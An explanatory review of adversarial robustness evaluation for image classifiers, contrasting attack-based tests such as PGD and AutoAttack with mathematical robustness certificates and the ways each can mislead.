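# How far adversarial robustness tests and robustness certificates can be trusted

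## What a robustness test shows and what a robustness certificate proves

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Most research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for an image, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. According to a guide to attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), researchers had shown by 2004 that such inputs could fool linear spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

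A developer can support a claim that a model resists adversarial examples with a robustness test or a robustness certificate. In a test, the developer attacks the model and reports how often the attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no change within stated limits can alter the model's answer. Tests tend to overstate a model's robustness, while certificates tend to understate it.

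### Small changes and how to measure them

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added faint, carefully chosen noise to a picture that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda". GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon". Its confidence was 57.7% for "panda" and 99.3% for "gibbon", according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the image. The two pictures look the same to a person. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's numerical scale is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

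Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model to explain why such a small change is enough. Suppose a classifier computes its score as a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker can raise the score by ε × m × n by moving every value by ε in the right direction. With 100,000 values and an ε of 0.007, the score rises by 700 times the average weight size, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

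A claim that a model resists small changes to its input needs a definition of "small". Researchers usually define it with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it, and its shape and extent depend on the norm. If an attacker changes each of 10,000 values by 0.007, the change has size 0.007 in ℓ∞ and 0.7 in ℓ2, so ε means very little unless the norm is stated.

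The norm and the radius are part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can tell what would count as breaking the defence. The attacker's goal depends on the application. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. If a developer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that makes a larger change may reveal something useful about the model, but it does not refute the claim.

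Researchers usually assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its structure and parameters. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with an old principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. They also point out that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not vice versa.

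*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier F as ε-locally robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. This means that F gives the same answer everywhere in the ball of radius ε around x. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. It is the number people want to know, but finding it exactly usually takes too much computation for all but small networks.

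### Why attacks bound robustness from above and certificates from below

An attack is a search through the ball for an input that the model gets wrong. If the search succeeds, it proves that the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can check this by running the model on the altered input. If the search fails, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the search missed it. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of some correctable mistake in how people apply them. Blind sampling is even weaker evidence. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

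A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the model's prediction is the same everywhere in a stated ball around an image. The radius of that ball is called the certified radius. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof. If it finds none, the image may still be robust.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 images, using the same norm and radius for all of them. The model classifies 900 correctly without an attack. An attack makes it misclassify 350 of these, and a verifier certifies 300 of the remaining 550. True robust accuracy is therefore between 30% and 55%. If a second team designs a better attack that causes 150 more errors, the upper bound drops to 40%. The lower bound stays at 30% because all 150 errors are on the 250 images that had been neither misclassified nor certified.

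| Images (of 1,000) | First attack | Better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 100 | 100 |
| Flipped by an attack | 350 | 500 |
| Neither flipped nor certified | 250 | 100 |
| Correct and certified | 300 | 300 |
| Range for robust accuracy | 30–55% | 30–40% |

Both columns describe the same model. The width of the range measures the testers' uncertainty, and they can narrow it from either end by using a stronger attack or a verifier that can prove more.

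*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a new attack that lowered the upper bound on one handwritten-digit classifier's robust accuracy by more than 22 percentage points. The earlier bound came from a heavy run of projected gradient descent, a standard attack that moves through the ball of allowed perturbations in many small steps, and it overstated the classifier's robustness by at least that much.

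The gap between the two bounds can also stay wide, with no way to tell which bound is loose. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives an early comparison of both bounds on the same networks. It counts errors instead of correct answers, so the attack gives the lower bound and the certificate gives the upper one. Attacks found few errors in a network trained on attacked images, but the certified upper bound was far higher. Either the network was robust and the certificate was loose, or the attack was weak. Only a network trained to be certifiable had both good robustness and reasonably close bounds.

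A certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer throughout one ball around one input, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "panda" would meet this guarantee on every ball. The lower figure in the example, 300, therefore counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified. Mangal and colleagues call the share of such images verified robust accuracy. They prove that no attacker who stays within ε can push a model's expected accuracy below its verified robust accuracy, provided that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant across each ball. Without a condition like this, an image inside the "panda" ball might show a gibbon, and the model would be right to change its answer.

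The theorem concerns the whole population of inputs, but a developer measures only a sample. If the measured 30% comes from 1,000 images drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95% confidence, that the figure for the population is at least 26%. This bound holds only while the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Carlini and colleagues count this dependence on the test inputs among the main limits of proofs about neural networks, and contrast them with proofs in cryptography, which do not depend on a particular set of examples.

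### Sound and complete

Everything above assumes that the certificates are true. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, so no ball it certifies contains a change of class. It is complete if it also certifies every true property, so any ball it does not certify contains an adversarial example.

A linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and answers according to the sign, illustrates soundness and completeness. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) gives its exact certified radius in ℓ2 as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from the input to the boundary between the classes. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, the length of w is 5, and the radius is 4. A verifier that reports 4 is sound and complete. One that reports 3 is sound but incomplete, because it leaves safe inputs between distances 3 and 4 uncertified. One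 that reports 4.1 is unsound, because the answer can change just beyond distance 4.

For deep networks no such simple formula exists, and deciding the question exactly is NP-complete, so the computing time can become impractical as networks get larger. Most verifiers that scale are therefore sound but incomplete, and they vary widely in how many robust inputs they fail to certify. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares several on one small network with a single hidden layer, at the same radius of 0.1. The loosest certified 12.31% of inputs, a middling one certified 52.31% in about 19 seconds per image, and the tightest certified 86.15% in about five and a half hours per image. Someone who saw only the first figure might well conclude that the network was fragile, even though at least 86% of those inputs were provably safe at that radius. Neither a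 failure to certify nor a failed attack is good evidence of how robust a network is.

A single adversarial example inside a certified ball proves that the certificate is false. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) contrasts this with a developer who reports 55% robust accuracy under attack and has therefore already admitted that the model fails on some images, so one more failure doesn't contradict the report. In the example, a false certificate would reduce the lower figure only from 300 images to 299. The more serious consequence would be doubt about the other 299 certificates, because they come from the same verifier, which was supposed never to err.

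Randomized smoothing certifies the majority vote of a model over many noisy copies of the input, and each certificate has a stated small chance of being wrong. Mangal and colleagues give 0.1% as the usual maximum for this chance for entry to a public leaderboard. Among 300 certificates at that rate, one would expect at most 0.3 false ones, so bad luck could explain a single counterexample but not a dozen.

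### Two meanings of "certificate"

Outside mathematics, a certificate is usually a document in which a company, an auditor or a public authority states that a system meets some requirement. "Attestation" is the clearer word for this. An attestation of robustness often rests on tests, and then it can be no stronger than the attacks the testers tried. Its signature and date add accountability, which is useful, but they do not prove that no other attack would succeed.

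A verifier produces a mathematical certificate by proving a property of the whole ball at once, without trying out particular changes, so the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has yet invented, as Mangal and colleagues stress. Researchers still use attack tests to check whether verifiers are as sound as their designers believe, and auditors use them to support attestations. The checks are needed because verifiers can be wrong. Jin and colleagues found adversarial examples inside computed radii that rounding errors had made too large, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents a bug that made a published certifier pass inputs as robust when they were not.

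Researchers disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. Carlini and colleagues prefer a proof when one is available, but argue that a defence can be credible once people who know it completely have seriously tried to break it and failed. Mangal and colleagues argue that only proof can end the contest between attackers and defenders, because a robustness figure measured with particular attacks holds only for those attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that today's certificates do not yet provide security, because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class but does not show whether the original class was correct or whether someone had already tampered with the input.

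## The case for attack-based testing done carefully

Researchers who rely on attack-based tests accept that many published tests were badly wrong, but they argue that those tests failed for reasons people can identify, check for and fix. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack gets past it, so its developers must try as hard as they can to break it. Their guidelines explain how to do this, and later researchers wrote programs that check whether an attack was working properly.

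Much of the advice consists of checks with predictable outcomes. An attacker who may make larger changes should succeed more often, and one who may change an image without limit should succeed every time. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the attack stopped too early. An attack that uses the model's internals should beat one that uses only its outputs. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty and the measured robustness too high.

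Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to publish their code and trained models, so that outsiders can attack exactly what the developers tested. In one review of defences from a 2018 conference, the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences fail to satisfy them all.

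### Projected gradient descent

Most tests of image classifiers start from projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack needs a loss, which is a number that is small when the model is confidently right and large when it is wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at p = 0.1 it is about 2.3. Despite its name, PGD in this form climbs: it looks for the point in the perturbation ball where the loss is highest. For the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

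x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)))

where y is the correct class, L the loss and α the step size. The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so all values move equally far.
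4. Project the result back into the ball by resetting any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 100 times or more, and then restart from other random points, because a single climb can get stuck on a low peak.

If a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. If the pixel starts at 103 and climbs in steps of 3, it reaches 106 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. For the ℓ2 norm, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection pulls the whole image back towards the original.

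PGD takes little compute and often works well, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two weaknesses: the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which the tester has to guess, and the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With logits of 10, 6 and 2, the top class gets a probability of about 98%. If a developer multiplies all logits by 100, the model classifies every input as before, but the computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the tester records the image as robust. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them, and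 it can happen unintentionally.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein replaced the step size and the loss, and combined the result with two older attacks in a package called AutoAttack. The tester has nothing to tune. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD with cross-entropy and an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and continues from the best point so far.
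- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is the gap between the correct class and its closest rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, with a minus sign. For logits of 10, 6 and 2 it equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a version that aims at each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn.
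- FAB looks for the nearest point at which the model changes its answer, instead of the highest loss within a fixed ball. It also tries nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using different attacks matters because each does badly on some models. On the model where APGD-CE did worst, it left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for APGD-DLR. One of the models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had the problem with oversized logits. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE alone and 40.22% under the four attacks together.

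"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, without adapting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. For the one exception, the difference was 0.03 points, and the developers had used a version of PGD that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts. So a careful test by the developers could match AutoAttack, but very few of them had run one.

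Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to evaluate more than 120 models. It fixes the threat model for each ranking, so developers can't choose a convenient ε or a weak attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack estimate, so a stronger attack designed for one model can correct that model's result.

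### Why a standard attack is not enough

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every defence, so the tester also needs an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence to target its weak point. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They still broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one.

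An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence. Suppose a defence compresses each image before classifying it. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so PGD fails. The attacker can still run the compression normally when computing the model's answer, and pretend it does nothing when computing the gradient. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the attack has to fool the detector too. The choice of loss also matters. Tramèr and colleagues found that many testers had maximised a loss that did not track success, so even a perfect search for its highest value could end at an image that doesn't fool the model.

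None of these tools was new in 2020. The developers had used them badly, which is encouraging because people can learn to use them well. But Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The quality of a test therefore depends on how well the tester understood the defence, which readers cannot judge from the robust accuracy alone.

### Checking the test itself

Researchers have developed several ways to examine the attack instead of the model. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six faults that make gradient-based attacks fail and gives a measurable sign of each.

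| Fault | Sign | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the problem component with a smooth approximation |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the image | Average over many random draws |
| Discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a harmless point | Keep the best point found |
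| Early stop | The last 10 steps still account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The altered image fools a simplified stand-in but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Use a different loss |

The "dead end" sign works because an attacker who can change the image without limit could replace it with one from another class. Pintor and colleagues found that even the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries discarded successes.

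They applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks, and no higher than 9% once the attacks were repaired. Two evaluations that they considered sound, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered no indicators. For one of the seven defences, an attack adapted to its noisy gradients lowered robust accuracy to 9%, compared with 67% under the original attack and 35% and 28% under the two APGD attacks.

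The indicators are harder to interpret when the model may really be robust. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six well-regarded models, and the "dead end" sign appeared for all of them, on at least two of ten images each. They called all six evaluations unreliable. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on models by three of the same groups. The two tests evidently used different models by Sehwag and colleagues, so those scores are not comparable. A model by Stutz and colleagues, apparently the same one in both tests, fell from 90% accuracy under APGD to 0% under AutoAttack. A model by Rebuffi and colleagues kept 61.9%, close to the earlier 64–65%. A triggered indicator is therefore a reason to try a better attack, but it does not predict how much robustness that attack will remove.

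Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack more directly by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they keep all layers of the defended network except the last. They draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε around the image and others on its surface, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, every sampled surface point is an adversarial example, because it lies within ε of the original image and gets a different label. They run the developers' own attack on this modified network, and the attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. They also run a blind random search with about as many queries to check that the task is not too easy.

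Of 13 published evaluations known or found to be too weak, 11 failed the test. Nobody had yet broken two of the defences involved. Against one of them, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less. The original attack on the other defence ignored its detector. An attack that accounted for the detector found the planted examples 99% of the time and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

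The two flawed evaluations that passed the test show where the method is weak. One used a correct attack but gave it the model's own prediction in place of the true label, so on some images the attack corrected the model's mistakes. The modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so this error had no effect in the test. In the other case, random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to expose a weak attack. Even an attack that finds the planted example in a network with a new last layer can miss the natural ones in the original model. Jung and Szyller's canary audit, described in a later section, plants examples during training instead.

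A tester also has to choose among many versions of the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one pass through the network, either forward to compute its answer or backward to compute a gradient. The study recorded the smallest successful change that any implementation found for each image. An implementation's "optimality" measures how close it comes to these best results over all perturbation sizes, and 100% means that it matched them on every image.

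Versions of the same attack performed very differently. For ℓ1, the norm that adds up the sizes of all changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, and these used up the query budget before the search had got far. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, one library's version of APGD scored 97% for the ℓ∞ norm and the original code only 39.1%. The two versions used different default losses. A developer could therefore report a high robust accuracy just because they installed a weak version of the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark as a way to choose an attack before testing a defence.

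No implementation reached 100%, so it helps to combine several. But the score is relative to the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved, so it does not reflect adversarial examples that all of them missed.

### The record of adversarial training

The main evidence that careful testing can give stable answers comes from adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues developed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). During training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. As the model changes, PGD finds new weak points to train on. The method leaves the model's gradients usable to an attacker, so later attacks had a fair chance of breaking it.

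Croce and Hein found that AutoAttack reduced the Madry model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same tests, several defences reported to be more robust than the Madry model on CIFAR-10 lost more than 20 percentage points and ended up below it. The five strongest CIFAR-10 models all used variants of adversarial training, and none lost more than 4.6 points.

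When Madry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same image, it reached many different peaks of the loss, all nearly the same height. If that holds in general, a better search would raise the loss only slightly. But the observation covers only peaks that a gradient search reaches, so a much higher and narrower one could still exist.

Results from 2026 support this. Scionis and colleagues built new combinations of attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used in designing the attacks. At the standard ℓ∞ limits, the new attacks with 12,000 queries did 0.2 points worse than AutoAttack on average. For ℓ2, which fewer developers had trained against, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. Six more years of work on attacks had thus changed the ℓ∞ figures very little. However, the new attacks all follow gradients, so they could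 all miss the same weaknesses.

Adversarial training has also improved. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested, the two best kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, on a sample of 1,000 images. They tested only a selection of models, so the top score on the RobustBench leaderboard may well be higher. A model with 67.8% accuracy still fails on about a third of images under attack, and adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent robust models are closer to standard models in accuracy than early ones were, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets.

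The record is strong evidence about adversarial training but weaker evidence about testing in general, since researchers singled out that method because it survived attacks. Tramèr and colleagues add that adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in it. Several developers combined it with their own defence, which made the training attack less effective and left the model less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

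### From one limit to a whole curve

A leaderboard that reports robust accuracy at a single ε doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls at larger ε. Carlini and colleagues already recommended plotting attack success against the size of the change to the input. Scionis and colleagues propose making this curve the standard result and fixing the number of queries so that every model is attacked with the same effort.

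Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that makes the model err. If an attack finds changes of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 (in units of 1/255) for five images, the measured robust accuracy is 80% at a limit of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. The same five numbers give the result at every other limit. A program starts with an empty set and adds queries wherever they improve the estimate most per query. It produces sets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each containing the smaller ones.

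Rankings depended heavily on the choice of ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied it for the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, a model by Gowal and colleagues came first in Scionis and colleagues' comparison of whole curves, but third at the usual 8/255, with 66.5% against 67.8% for the two leaders. It ranked in the bottom half under each of the other norms. A developer who can choose the norm and ε can therefore choose ones that favour their model.

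More queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, the tester can therefore reject the new model with a third of the queries. Accepting it takes more queries, because a curve that looks good after 4,000 may still fall.

The proposal's pool contains only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not faithfully test defences that mask their gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. For an unfamiliar defence, the curve should supplement AutoAttack and an adaptive attack.

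### Attacks that nobody has tried

These checks look only for known faults, so passing them rules out the listed ways an attack can fail but does not show that no other attack would succeed. Pintor and colleagues concede this, and compare their indicators to software testing, which can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. The limitation matters in practice because researchers can deliberately hide counterexamples from strong attacks, as a later section describes.

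Defenders of testing can reply that cryptography also relies heavily on failed attacks as evidence. Nobody has proved that AES, a standard cipher, is secure. People trust it because its design is public and skilled cryptanalysts have tried to break it for more than two decades. Carlini and colleagues took their white-box assumption from the same field. If failed attacks can justify trust in a cipher, they can in principle justify some trust in a classifier.

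How far to trust a record of failed attacks depends on what people attacked, and the cipher's record is stronger. AES is one fixed algorithm that thousands of people have studied, while every newly trained classifier is a new object that perhaps only its developers have attacked. Only the training method has a long record. Cryptanalysts also look for much smaller weaknesses, and would abandon a cipher that failed on a third of messages. The record of adversarial training supports the claim that 67.8% is close to the model's true robust accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model is secure. A developer who uses the method unchanged can have some of the same confidence in a new model's measured accuracy. A developer who invents a new kind of defence has little basis for confidence at first, however many checks the first evaluation passes.

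## The case for mathematical proof

Researchers who favour certificates point to the same broken defences as those who favour careful testing, but they doubt that better tests can establish whether a defence is robust. When a stronger attack appears, the measured robust accuracy falls, developers respond with a new defence, and the cycle repeats. Mangal and colleagues argue that a proof ends this cycle, at least against attackers who keep their changes to the input within the limit ε.

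*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, describes two steps that reduced the computation such proofs need. In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter replaced the exact set of outputs that a network can produce over a ball with a larger convex set that contains it and is much easier to search. If no output in the larger set changes the predicted class, the network is robust throughout the ball. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter gave a certified radius for randomized smoothing, a method that treats the classifier as a black box and so puts no limit on its size or design.

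A developer can use a certifier at three stages. During training, they can reward the model for answers that the certifier can prove. After training, they can count the test images that are both classified correctly and certified. Once the model is in use, the system can certify each input and refuse to answer when the proof fails.

Checking each input as it arrives gives a guarantee that no test set can give. Suppose an attacker alters an image by at most ε, and the system certifies that the model gives the same answer for every image within ε of the altered one. The original is one of those images, so the attack hasn't changed the model's answer, and the system can guarantee this without knowing the original. The argument also avoids the dependence on test inputs that Carlini and colleagues count among the main limits of proofs about neural networks. The model's answer can still be wrong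 for both images, though. Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker can alter images so that the proof fails and the system refuses to answer.

### Why start with small changes

Mangal and colleagues also defend the use of ℓp balls, which contain every input within a set distance of the original, measured by a norm such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Critics say the balls are too small, because real attackers don't stay within them, and too generous, because few attackers control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues reply that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. They argue that an attacker who can make larger changes can usually make tiny ones too, so a model that fails on imperceptible changes can't withstand the full range.

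They add that nobody can define, in a form a verifier could use, which images mean the same thing to a person. A developer could train a second model to judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker could fool both models at once. A ball of pixel values, by contrast, has an exact definition. Researchers have also extended the same methods to changes that don't form such a ball, such as rotations, for which they limit the angle.

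This is a good reason to begin with small balls, but "minimal requirement" is a modest claim. The requirement does not cover changes outside the ball, which a later section examines. A model that fails it may still be safe from an attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign, because that attacker cannot make most of the changes in the ball.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove something about a whole ball at once. The verifier replaces each input value with an interval and works out which interval each neuron's output must lie in, layer by layer. A small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output shows how this works:

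y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, the most common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the original input is (0.5, 0.5), the attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, and the model's answer changes if y reaches 0.3. Both values then lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The same holds for x₂ − x₁.
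2. ReLU removes the negative part, so each hidden neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output y is the sum of the two, so it lies between 0 and 0.4.

Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, the verifier cannot certify the input. But y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which never exceeds 0.2, so the input is robust. The bound is too high because intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same inputs. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and at that point the second neuron's output is 0. In a deep network, these overestimates build up from layer to layer.

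Developers use the method in training because it is very fast. They add the interval bounds to the loss, so the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow.

Convex relaxation, the approach of Wong and Kolter, keeps more information. Instead of two numbers per neuron, the verifier can keep straight lines that lie above and below the neuron's output. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 0.1. Adding the two lines for the example gives

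y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1 + (x₂ − x₁)/2 + 0.1 = 0.2

The inputs cancel, and the verifier has proved the exact maximum. In most networks, there is a gap between the lines and the true output, so the method remains incomplete. Cullen and colleagues note that its bounds are typically tighter than interval bounds, but that both methods need too much time and memory for complex models or high-dimensional data.

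### Branch and bound

A verifier that fails to prove a property can divide the problem into cases and try again. In the example, it can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first neuron outputs x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2, and the second outputs 0. So y ≤ 0.2.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the second neuron outputs at most 0.2 and the first outputs 0. Again y ≤ 0.2.

The two cases cover every input in the ball, so y is always below 0.3 and the verifier can certify the input. The split helps only if the verifier uses the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ when it bounds the second neuron. If it used only the plain interval for that neuron, it would again allow a value of 0.2 and get the old bound of 0.4.

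Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier bounds the output, and if the bound is too loose, it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign. It drops every case it can prove and keeps splitting the others. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it stops and reports a counterexample. Once it has fixed the sign of every neuron's input in a case, the network is a linear function there, which standard methods can check exactly. The procedure is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

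The number of cases can double with every split, so 20 undecided neurons can produce more than a million cases, and 300 can produce more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tight bounds let the verifier drop most cases early. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools all combined branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds the conditions from each split into its linear bounds.

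Even so, verification still takes a lot of computing time. One set of problems for the competition came from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to certify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It did not settle 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. At 1,000 seconds each, these failures alone took almost five weeks of machine time. Networks not trained for certification are usually even harder to verify. Mangal and colleagues cite a small adversarially trained network on which leading verifiers needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of the cases. They conclude that certification is useful mainly when the developer trains the model for it, and they see little prospect of complete verification for large networks.

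### Lipschitz certification

Interval and linear bounds take new work for every input. Lipschitz certification does most of the work once, for the whole network. A function has a Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Take the margin, which is the winning class's score minus a rival's score, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of that margin. Moving the input by ε can reduce the margin by at most L·ε. The answer therefore stays the same throughout the ball if, for every rival class,

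margin > L · ε

With a margin of 3 and an L of 2, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the model's answer. The exact radius given earlier for a linear classifier is a special case in which L is the length of the weight vector. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports that the check takes milliseconds per input, which is fast enough for a system in use. Murray also examines how rounding affects the guarantee, which a later section covers.

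Some researchers define L for the whole list of scores instead of for a single margin. Under the ℓ2 norm, the radius is then the margin divided by √2·L. The √2 is needed because an attacker can lower the top class's score and raise another class's score at the same time.

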